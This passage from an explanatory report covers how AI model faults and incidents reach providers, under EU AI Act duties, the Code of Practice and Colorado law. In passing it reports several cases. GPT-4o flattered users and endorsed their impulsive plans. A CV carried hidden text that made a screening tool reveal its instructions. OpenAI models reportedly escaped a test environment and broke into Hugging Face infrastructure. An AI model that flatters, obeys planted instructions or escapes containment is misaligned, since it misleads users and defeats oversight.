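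Customers also build products that compensate for a model's faults, and fixing a fault can break those products. Suppose a model usually leaves a 20% sales tax out of prices, and a shop's software adds it afterwards. If the provider trains the model to include the tax, the shop will charge it twice, and an item that should cost €120 will cost €144. Removing a provider's own workaround can cause similar problems. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround it had added in December 2024 because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed the bug that discarded the most likely word. When Anthropic replaced the faulty method with an exact one, it warned that a few users might need to adjust one of their settings.

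Before releasing a fix, the provider should rerun the case in the report and a broad set of unrelated tasks. Small improvements take many runs to detect. If a new version halves a fault rate from 4% to 2%, the provider needs about 1,140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The provider can't test every customer's product, but it can limit the damage from faults it misses by releasing the change to a small share of traffic first. Customers who keep their own test questions can run them before they switch.

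### Telling the reporter and other customers

The person who reported the fault needs to know which version contains the fix so that she can test it and remove her workaround. Other customers may not know they had a problem. A useful notice lists the affected models and platforms, the dates, the symptoms and anything customers need to check again. If a fault in the model caused the bank's assistant to quote wrong fees for a month, the bank will want to find the customers who received them, and it may depend on the software company to pass on the notice.

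Late or incomplete notice makes this harder. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reports that by 9 September 2025, Anthropic had disclosed on its status page that a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests produced worse answers between 5 August and 4 September. Some customers may therefore have acted on those answers for a month without knowing about the bug. On 12 September, Anthropic updated that page, *Model output quality* (2025), to list Opus 3 among the models affected by one of the bugs. An Opus 3 customer who had checked the page three days earlier could have concluded that no action was needed.

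A provider with logs may be able to identify and write to the customers that a fault affected. Under zero data retention, it may have to notify everyone who used the model while the fault was present. If the fault is a jailbreak, the provider has to withhold the details until the fix is in place, because a notice that helps customers check their products could also help attackers.

### Who supplied the signal, and how long the fix took

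OpenAI's fastest well-documented change to a model followed complaints about flattery. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and even endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised slower remedies, including changes to training.

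OpenAI believes that user feedback also probably amplified the flattery, because the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal and users can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in a small trial seemed to like it.

The times in the table start from different events, because the published accounts do not always give the date of the first report.

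| Case | Source of the signal | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | Instructions, then the model version | 2 days from full release to new instructions, about 4 to the earlier version |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Security protections | 1 business day from the report |
| Claude's routing bug, August–September 2025 | Users | Routing of requests | 30 days from the bug to the first fix, 44 until Bedrock had it |
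| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Users | Reasoning effort, a software bug and an instruction | 34, 15 and 4 days from each change to its repair |

The UK's AI Security Institute, another government body, also supplied reports that led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. From May to August 2025, the institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around them. OpenAI responded with product changes, better enforcement and further training of its classifiers. The institute had access to unreleased safeguards and met OpenAI about once a week, an arrangement few customers could expect.

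Downstream companies appear less often in these accounts. In the Claude Code case, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. The blog rentierdigital.xyz, a second-hand source, says that a director at the chip maker AMD, a deployer in this case, published an analysis of 234,760 tool calls to show that the tool's work for her team had deteriorated. The blog notes that Anthropic disputed some of her interpretations. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether her analysis influenced the repairs.

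Microsoft reported misuse to OpenAI in 2025, although it was not acting as an integrator. Its incident response team was investigating a break-in when it found malware that used OpenAI's API to relay commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* dates the discovery to July. The team shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account, according to Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025). Neither article gives OpenAI's response time.

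The clearest public evidence of an integrator and a provider handling a fault together comes from GitHub Copilot, though only for outages. On 23 February 2026, 6% of Copilot's requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 failed until the provider repaired the fault, about an hour and a half after it began. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) says automatic notices directed affected users to other models in the meantime. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a longer disruption on 16 July, when GitHub told users it was working with the provider, which brought the problem under control after about four and a half hours. Neither source says which company saw the fault first, and both companies could measure failed requests on their own systems.

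## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires deployers, the companies that use a high-risk AI system, to report certain failures to the provider of the finished system, usually an integrator. The Act does not require the integrator to pass these reports on to the company that made the model. The deployers' duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

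High-risk systems come in two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the running of critical infrastructure. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is part of a product that needs an outside safety check under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. A bank would have the duties described below for an AI system that scores loan applicants, but not for a chat assistant that answers questions about card payments. The wrong dispute deadline therefore falls outside these rules, however many customers it misleads.

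### Three occasions for a report

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, and Article 26(5) contains three of them, each with its own trigger and recipients. The European Commission's *Article 26* prints the legal text under a short summary, which says that deployers must inform providers and authorities of any risks or incidents. The summary is not binding and is broader than the law.

| What the deployer has noticed | Whom it must tell | How soon | What else it must do |
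|---|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's own monitoring | The system's provider | No time limit | Keep monitoring the system |
| Reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Suspend use |
| A serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | Report in the provider's place if it cannot reach the provider |

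A market surveillance authority is the national body that polices high-risk AI systems. An importer brings a foreign company's system onto the EU market, and a distributor resells it.

Article 72 requires the system's provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and some of that data may come from deployers. An employer might notice, for example, that a screening tool misreads CVs laid out in two columns. The requirement to pass on such routine information is the only one of the deployer's three duties that covers ordinary faults. It is also the vaguest, since it applies only "where relevant", and the Act doesn't explain what that means or prescribe a form.

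A suspected risk is more serious than routine information. Under Article 79, it means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable for the product's purpose. A near miss can qualify even if nobody was harmed. If a pharmacist catches a doubled antibiotic dose before the nurse gives it, and the hospital's assistant is a high-risk system, the hospital would probably have to report the error and stop using the assistant. Having to stop gives deployers a reason to classify the event as routine information instead, particularly if they have no other way to do the work.

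After a serious incident, the deployer must contact the provider before anyone else. The Act contains no reason for this order, but a provider, unlike a single deployer such as a hospital, can warn other customers or switch off a faulty function. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

Some deployers have lighter duties. Law enforcement authorities do not have to share sensitive operational data. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. That provision mentions only monitoring, so a bank whose credit-scoring system caused a serious incident would probably still have to inform the system's provider.

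Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs and no other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for only 30 days. The logs that the Act requires deployers to keep are records of events and need not contain every prompt and answer, so an employer could comply and still be unable to show what the model received.

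### Which incidents are serious

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

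The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. If a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong answer and prescribes the wrong drug, the system can still have led to the patient's harm.

Most jailbreaks do not meet this definition because they produce only text. If a visitor gets a bank's assistant to explain card cloning but never clones a card, none of the four outcomes has occurred. The duty to report a suspected risk rarely applies either, because it concerns use in accordance with the instructions, which someone who jailbreaks a system is normally ignoring. A jailbreak might still be relevant to the provider's routine monitoring, but only if the system is high-risk, and most general chatbots are not.

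Misuse often causes harm, but the Act's reporting duty frequently doesn't apply because the Act doesn't cover that kind of harm or the system isn't high-risk. A fraudster who polishes his text messages with an ordinary chatbot isn't using a high-risk system. If a victim loses €300, that is probably not serious harm to property, and it is unclear whether money counts as property under the Act. The company whose product he used may also never learn about the victim.

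The table applies the rules to events of the kinds already described, as they would stand once the high-risk duties apply.

| Event | Serious incident? | Duty on the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's chat assistant gives the wrong dispute deadline | No | None, because the system is not high-risk |
| An applicant hides text in a CV that makes a screening tool reveal its instructions | No | At most, routine information to the tool's provider |
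| A screening tool rejects women in breach of equality law | Yes | Tell the tool's provider, then the authority |
| A hospital assistant doubles a dose and a pharmacist notices in time | No | If it is a high-risk medical device, tell its provider and the authority, and suspend use |
| The same assistant doubles a dose and the child becomes seriously ill | Yes | If it is a high-risk medical device, tell its provider, then the authority |

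Authorities may apply the definition of a serious incident differently. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of assessing the threshold uniformly as a central problem, especially for high-risk systems. A death is easy to recognise, but a court can take years to decide whether a pattern of rejections breaches equality law. Under the Act, companies are expected to form a view within days.

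### Deadlines for the system's provider

Once the system's provider knows of a serious incident, Article 73 requires it to report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. It must do so immediately after it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also sets outer limits:

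- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states

A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. An integrator that usually fixes errors by rewriting a prompt within the hour would have to inform the authorities before making such a change.

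The limits run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. If they can run from the day the deployer becomes aware, a slow deployer uses up the provider's time. If a hospital waited 12 days to tell the software company, the company would then have three days left to report an ordinary serious incident, and would already have missed the 10-day limit for a death. The phrase may instead refer only to deployers that report in the provider's place.

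The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on such questions by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice inviting comments on a draft and a reporting template, appeared on 26 September, about eight weeks late. The draft (European Commission, 2025) interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within that time, its duties pass to the deployer. An employer that emails a software company on Friday evening and gets no reply could therefore become responsible on Saturday evening for reporting on software it cannot inspect.

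The 24-hour rule is not binding and may have since changed. Latham & Watkins expected a final version of the guidance to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which covers guidance published up to 20 July 2026, mentions draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and final ones on transparency. It mentions neither final guidance on serious incidents nor the guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain that the Commission must issue under Article 96. The July 2026 amendments extended the Article 96 guidelines to cover deployers' duties under Article 26, but set no date for that part.

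For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits AI Act notifications to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has a reporting system for injuries. The case of the child who became ill after a doubled dose would therefore be reported to the device authority. A similar limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

A different authority is responsible when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has exclusive competence over most such systems and receives their serious incident reports, with exceptions that include Annex I products and critical infrastructure. If a model provider sold its own recruitment tool, an employer's report about the tool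 would go directly to the model's maker.

### No duty to tell the model provider

For everyone else, the report reaches the integrator and the authority. The provisions covering integrators and model providers mostly require model providers to inform integrators. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the Act marked up with the July 2026 changes.

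| Article | What it provides | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| 25(2) | A system's original provider helps a company that has turned the system into a high-risk one | To the new provider |
| 25(4) | A supplier of a model or component agrees in writing what help it will give the provider of a high-risk system | To the integrator |
| 53 | A model provider documents what its model can and cannot do | To integrators and, on request, authorities |
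| 55 | The provider of a model with systemic risk reports serious incidents | To the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| 89(2) | An integrator may complain that a model provider has broken the Act | To the AI Office |

The imbalance is clearest in Article 25(2), which since July 2026 has expressly required the original provider to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The Act contains no matching duty for a company that discovers a new failure mode to tell the original provider, or for an integrator that discovers one in a model to tell the model's provider.

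Article 25(4) comes closest to creating a way for reports to reach the model provider. The written agreement has to cover the information, technical access and assistance that the integrator needs to meet its own obligations. Those include investigating serious incidents, so an integrator that cannot explain a failure can ask the model provider for help, and the provider will then learn of the failure. An integrator that can fix its product with a new instruction has no need to ask. The agreement could also require the integrator to report faults, but the Act doesn't require such a clause. It is less clear how Article 25(4) works for open models. The article exempts free and open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models, and a company that publishes weights for anyone to download does not ordinarily sign agreements with the people who download them.

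Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and inform the AI Office of them without undue delay, which gives these providers a reason to want reports. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 applies only to the model provider, so it does not require a hospital or software company that knows about an incident to share it.

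OpenAI used this route in 2026, when it disclosed to the AI Office that its models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into part of the infrastructure of the model library Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The case offers little evidence about upstream reports, because OpenAI was testing its own models and no integrator was involved.

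Article 89 gives integrators the right to complain about breaches of the law, not about faults in a model. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office has opened a channel for integrators that suspect a model provider of infringing Articles 53 to 55. An integrator could use it if the provider withheld the required documentation, but a model's misreading of a price list is not by itself a breach of those articles. Deployers such as banks and hospitals cannot use this channel unless they also build systems, and the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of model providers.

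When a high-risk system presents a risk, Article 20, on corrective action, requires the system's provider to investigate the causes, where applicable together with the deployer that reported the risk. It does not mention the model provider. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in a component to whoever makes it.

A deployer that wants to contact the model provider directly might not know who it is. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include the system provider's contact details, but not the model provider's name.

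### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the July 2025 Code of Practice sets out commitments that providers of models with systemic risk can follow to meet Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the article and show how it does so.

Measure 3.5 commits signatories to monitoring their models after release. It lists methods they should take into account, including end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident report forms, bug bounties and information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. These are examples, so a signatory can choose others. The monitoring covers systemic risks, chiefly help with biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory could monitor diligently for all of these without looking for errors such as a doubled dose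 or a wrong transfer fee.

Measure 9.1 covers all serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights, but not lesser ones. Signatories review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also make it easier for integrators, users and other third parties to report relevant information, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". That condition considerably weakens the commitment, because the measure doesn't clearly oblige a signatory without such a channel to create one. The measure also places no obligation on customers, who are not parties to the Code.

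Measure 9.2 requires a signatory to document a serious incident's dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the signatory's response. The signatory must also analyze the root cause, including the outputs that contributed to the harm, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed. The record also includes near misses, as evidence of a pattern connected with the incident. Integrators or deployers hold much of this information, and the Code requires signatories to report it only to the best of their knowledge, which may excuse large gaps.

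Measure 9.3 sets deadlines that resemble those in Article 73 but start from a different event.

| | Article 73 | Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the high-risk system | Provider of the model with systemic risk |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
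| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident | The signatory learns that its model was involved |
| Later reports | A complete report, with no fixed date | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

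act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* presents the stages in the right-hand column as obligations under the Act. The five-day limit, the four-weekly updates and the 60-day final report come from the Code, and an integrator that looked for them in Article 73 would not find them.

When the reporting period starts matters more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March after a hospital's AI assistant gives a wrong answer, and both the hospital and the integrator report on time. If the model provider first learns from a newspaper on 1 September that its model was involved, its 10 days end on 11 September. A report filed that day would meet the deadline more than six months after the death, and other hospitals may have received the same wrong answer by then. The commitment to review media reports and other sources should make such a delay less likely,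 but the original press coverage might not name the model. Measure 9.4 has signatories keep their documentation for at least five years, which helps investigators later but doesn't help the provider learn of the incident sooner.

### Fines and orders to stop

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The July 2026 amendments extended that rule to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees and stay within certain financial limits. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million could therefore be fined at most €3.6 million. The maximum for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million.

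The same maximum fine applies to breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), which the amendments added to the list of offences. A model provider could therefore be fined for refusing to agree what help it will give an integrator. No rule requires an integrator to tell the model provider about a fault, so it could not be fined for failing to do so.

That list omits Article 73 but includes Article 16, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with procedures for reporting serious incidents. National authorities could treat a missing report as a breach of Article 16, or member states could set their own penalty for failing to report. The AI Office has a simpler task with the systems it supervises, because the amendments let it fine a company for breaking any provision that applies to that company.

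Companies may fear corrective orders more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects authorities to issue more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance might do more damage than a single fine. A company that voluntarily reports a fault may still receive such an order.

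### When the duties begin

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament and Council regulation that amends the AI Act, changed the timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication and less than a week before most high-risk duties were due to start.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for providers of general-purpose models |
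| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those articles, and on a literal reading Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance, with a voluntary template, on plans for monitoring under Article 72 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 26 and other high-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
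| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 72 and 73 appear to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, because the Omnibus gives them no new one. They are in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 73* confirms from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although the Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and Article 26. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same reading for most Annex I products and treats the Omnibus as having brought their duties forward. The original Act had delayed the classification rule for these products until August 2027, together with "the corresponding obligations" elsewhere in the Act. The new wording no longer mentions those obligations.

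That reading leads to odd results. Articles 72 and 73 apply to providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 72 requires providers to check that their systems continue to meet technical requirements that do not yet apply. And under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the Chapter III date, such as a recruitment tool first sold in November 2026, only if its design changes significantly from that date. It seems more likely that the recruitment tool's provider has no enforceable duty under Article 73 before 2 December 2027. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a provider whose system contributed to a death would be unwise to rely on that argument.

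Article 111(2) will matter long after 2027. According to the Omnibus's explanatory recitals, it applies based on the date the first unit of a type and model of system went on the market. A recruitment tool first sold on 1 December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly, while one first sold a day later has to comply from the start. An integrator that replaces the underlying model with a newer version may have changed the design significantly, but the recitals do not cover that case. If a new model counts as a significant change, many tools will come under the rules as model providers retire old versions. Otherwise, a tool could behave quite differently from the one on sale in 2027 and still be exempt.

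### A biased recruitment tool in 2028

Suppose an Irish employer screens job applicants with a tool that a Dublin software company built on another company's model. The model has systemic risk, and its provider has signed the Code. The tool puts forward 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, as in the earlier example. If the tool treated men and women alike and the applicants were equally qualified, chance would produce a gap at least this large in only about one in 200 such groups of applicants.

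| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The software company first sells the tool. | All high-risk duties apply, because the date is after 2 December 2027. |
| 1 to 31 March | The employer screens the 400 applicants. | It has to monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. |
| 3 April | An analyst at the employer notices the gap. | The employer now has reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights. |
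| 4 April | The employer tells the software company and the Irish authority, and stops using the tool. | Article 26(5), suspected risk |
| 18 April | After comparing qualifications, the employer concludes that the tool discriminated unlawfully. It tells the software company and then the authority. | Article 26(5), serious incident |
| 20 April | The software company reproduces the gap with matched CVs. | It has to report immediately, since its tool was probably the cause. |
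| 21 April | It sends the authority an incomplete report. | Article 73(5) allows this. |
| 28 April | The authority decides what measures to take. | Article 73(8) gives it seven days from the notification. |
| 3 May | | The 15-day limit would have ended, had the software company still been unsure of the cause. |
| 12 May | The software company finds that the model marks down CVs that mention a career break for childcare. It informs the authority and adds an instruction to ignore such breaks. | Article 73(6) requires an investigation and corrective action. |

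The dates depend on judgements that the companies could dispute. If the authority decided that the employer knew of a serious incident by 3 April, the 15 days would have ended on 18 April. If the same bias had appeared at the same time in three member states, the authority might have called it a widespread infringement, and the deadline would have been 20 April. If the software company had not answered the message of 18 April, the draft guidance would have made the employer responsible for the report on 19 April.

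The employer also has a strong reason to avoid the conclusion it reached on 18 April. The incident is serious because it involves a breach of equality law, and the employer probably committed that breach. Article 73(7) requires the authority to pass on the provider's report to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which could then act against the employer. On 3 April, the employer could have treated the gap as a statistical curiosity and sent the software company a routine note, or sent nothing.

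By 12 May, the employer and the software company have done everything the Act requires of them, but the model provider may still not know about the incident. If the software company chooses to tell the provider on 15 May, the provider has until 30 May under the Code to send a first report to the AI Office. It must then send an update by 27 June. If it releases a corrected model on 20 July and considers the incident resolved, its final report is due by 18 September.

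If the software company tells nobody, the model provider could still learn of the incident indirectly. Article 73(11) requires the Irish authority to notify the Commission of the incident immediately, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. If the report names the model the tool used, an official there might notice and ask the model provider about it, but no provision requires the official to do so. Meanwhile, any other screening tool built on the same model could keep marking down parents.

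The model provider may also lose evidence during the delay. If it keeps API logs for 30 days, its records of the March applications will have expired by the end of April, before the software company has found the cause. The Act does not require the software company to send its matched CVs and instructions instead.

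## What Colorado and other US rules require

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required the developer of a discriminatory AI system to warn its other customers after receiving a credible report from a deployer. Deployers did not have to send such reports, and the state has never enforced the law. Its replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, has no incident reporting provisions. Newer rules in California, New York and Washington cover developers of the most capable models and give banks, hospitals and employers little or no role in reporting.

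### What Colorado meant by algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which the governor approved on 17 May 2024, dealt with one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic, such as age, disability, race, religion, sex or limited proficiency in English.

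Because the definition included "impact", discrimination did not have to be intentional. But the impact had to be unlawful, so a gap between two groups was not enough by itself. In the earlier example, where a screening tool put forward 30% of the men and 18% of the women, an employer would have had to decide whether the law forbade that result before it knew whether it had anything to report. A company's own tests for bias did not count as discrimination, which made it safer to run them.

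The duties applied to high-risk systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law did not cover the wrong dispute deadline, a doubled antibiotic dose, a jailbreak or a fraudster's text messages, because none of these is discrimination.

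Colorado defined a "developer" as anyone doing business in the state who developed an AI system, or who deliberately changed one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under this definition, the developer of a recruitment tool built on another company's model is primarily the integrator.

### Two 90-day deadlines and a missing link

The law gave developers and deployers separate duties to report discrimination. Both had to act without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days at most.

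| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the 90 days | Its own testing shows that a system in use has caused discrimination or is reasonably likely to have done so, or a deployer sends a credible report that the system has caused it | It discovers that the system has caused discrimination |
| Whom it must tell | The attorney general, and all known deployers and other developers of the system | The attorney general |
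| What it must disclose | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination from the system's intended uses | The discovery |

No clause required the deployer to tell the developer about discrimination, so the developer's duty to warn others could depend on a voluntary report. The attorney general would have known about the discrimination but did not have to tell the developer either.

If an employer in Denver had concluded on 1 March that its screening tool discriminated against women, it would have had until 30 May to notify the attorney general. If it had also chosen to write to the software company on 30 May, the company would have had until 28 August to warn the other employers using the tool. Those employers could have gone on rejecting women for almost six months after the first one knew. If the Denver employer had not written, the others would have had to rely on the software company's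 own tests. The EU normally allows 15 days for a comparable report to an authority, but its rule, like Colorado's, does not require a report to the model provider.

The 2024 law did contain one possible route to the model provider. It would have required the software company to tell "other developers" of the recruitment tool about the bias, but it is unclear whether the provider counted as one. A general-purpose model fits the law's broad definition of an AI system, but the company that made the model did not necessarily develop the tool. The notice would also have described a risk of discrimination without including the CVs, instructions and outputs that the provider's engineers need to reproduce the fault.

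The Colorado General Assembly gave developers a reason to ask for credible reports, which they might otherwise have preferred not to receive because each one could start their 90-day period. In a case brought by the attorney general, a company could defend itself by showing that it had discovered and cured its violation through feedback it had encouraged from deployers or users. It also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. But a company could use the same defence if it found the violation through an internal review or adversarial testing, which weakened the incentive to open a reporting channel to its customers.

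Deployers had to check at least once a year that each high-risk system was not causing discrimination. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff was exempt from this check if it met certain conditions, including not having trained the system on its own data. It still had to notify the attorney general of any discrimination it discovered.

The lack of express confidentiality could also have deterred reporting. The law expressly exempted impact assessments, which are written analyses of a system's risks, from public records requests when the attorney general demanded them, but it did not expressly exempt notices of discovered discrimination.

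### How the law ended before anyone enforced it

The duties were originally set to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after a special legislative session failed to produce a compromise, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). On 14 May 2026, he signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repeals and replaces the 2024 law.

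The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the 2024 law "will not take effect", which is right in practice. But the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, apart from a few provisions that do not include the repeal. On a literal reading, the old duties have therefore been law since 30 June 2026 and will remain so until the end of the year.

A federal court order of 27 April bars Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from enforcing the state's 2024 law while a lawsuit continues. He had also confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). An employer that discovers discrimination in November 2026 and does not report it therefore faces no penalty under the 2024 law, although it may still have broken other laws against discrimination.

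### What the new law makes companies tell each other

The 2026 law regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces output such as a score, ranking or recommendation about a person. Its main duties apply when that output materially influences a decision in areas such as employment, lending, housing or insurance. The law generally does not cover chat systems that only answer questions, if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

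| From | To | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Deployer | Intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review | From 1 January 2027 |
| Developer | Deployer | Notice of material updates, and of changes to the system's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation | Within a reasonable time |
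| Deployer | Consumer | Notice that it uses such a system | Before the system influences a decision |
| Deployer | Consumer | An explanation of an adverse decision, the system's part in it and the consumer's rights | Within 30 days of the decision |
| Deployer | Developer | Nothing | |

The Colorado General Assembly removed both 90-day reporting duties, and the new law does not require anyone to notify the attorney general, a developer or another deployer that a system has discriminated or failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, a research group's comparison of the two laws, also lists the reporting of algorithmic discrimination among the parts that legislators removed.

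The developer's notice of updates is the closest thing to a warning. If the software company changes its tool so that it no longer marks down career breaks, and the change affects how the tool ranks applicants, the company has to notify every deployer. The notice might lead an attentive employer to ask what was wrong before, but the company does not have to explain why it made the change or say that earlier results were biased. It can publish the details in its release notes as long as it tells each deployer directly that they are there.

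The letters to consumers will not reveal a pattern either, because each one explains a single decision. In the example of 400 applicants, the tool puts forward 96 people and the employer may have to send letters to the other 304. None of these letters has to mention that men succeeded at a higher rate than women, and the employer does not have to send copies to the software company.

A rejected applicant can ask the employer for the system's name, version number and developer, if the developer has given the employer that information. She could then complain to the developer, which an applicant under the EU's rules might find hard. But the developer named will often be the software company rather than the model provider, and she can describe only her own case.

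The model provider may also count as a developer. The new definition includes companies that make a component designed, marketed or contracted for use in a covered system, but excludes a company whose component is used in such a system without its actual knowledge. If a provider advertises its model for screening job applicants but does not know which customers use it that way, an upstream report about a biased shortlist would give it that knowledge, and possibly the duties of a developer. The risk is smaller for a provider that markets its model only for general use, because its model may not fit the definition of a component.

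Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, and developers' records must include version identifiers and change logs. These could help an investigator work out which version of a tool rejected an applicant, long after a model provider's 30-day logs have expired. But the records are meant to show compliance with the law and don't have to include the prompts and outputs behind each decision.

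The new law's liability rules may encourage some voluntary reports. In a discrimination case, a court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their shares in the violation. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A deployer that can no longer rely on such a term has more reason to document that the tool was at fault, and a prompt report to the developer would help. The developer is liable in such a case only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to, so its lawyers will want to know how the deployer used the tool.

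### Reasons for and against the change

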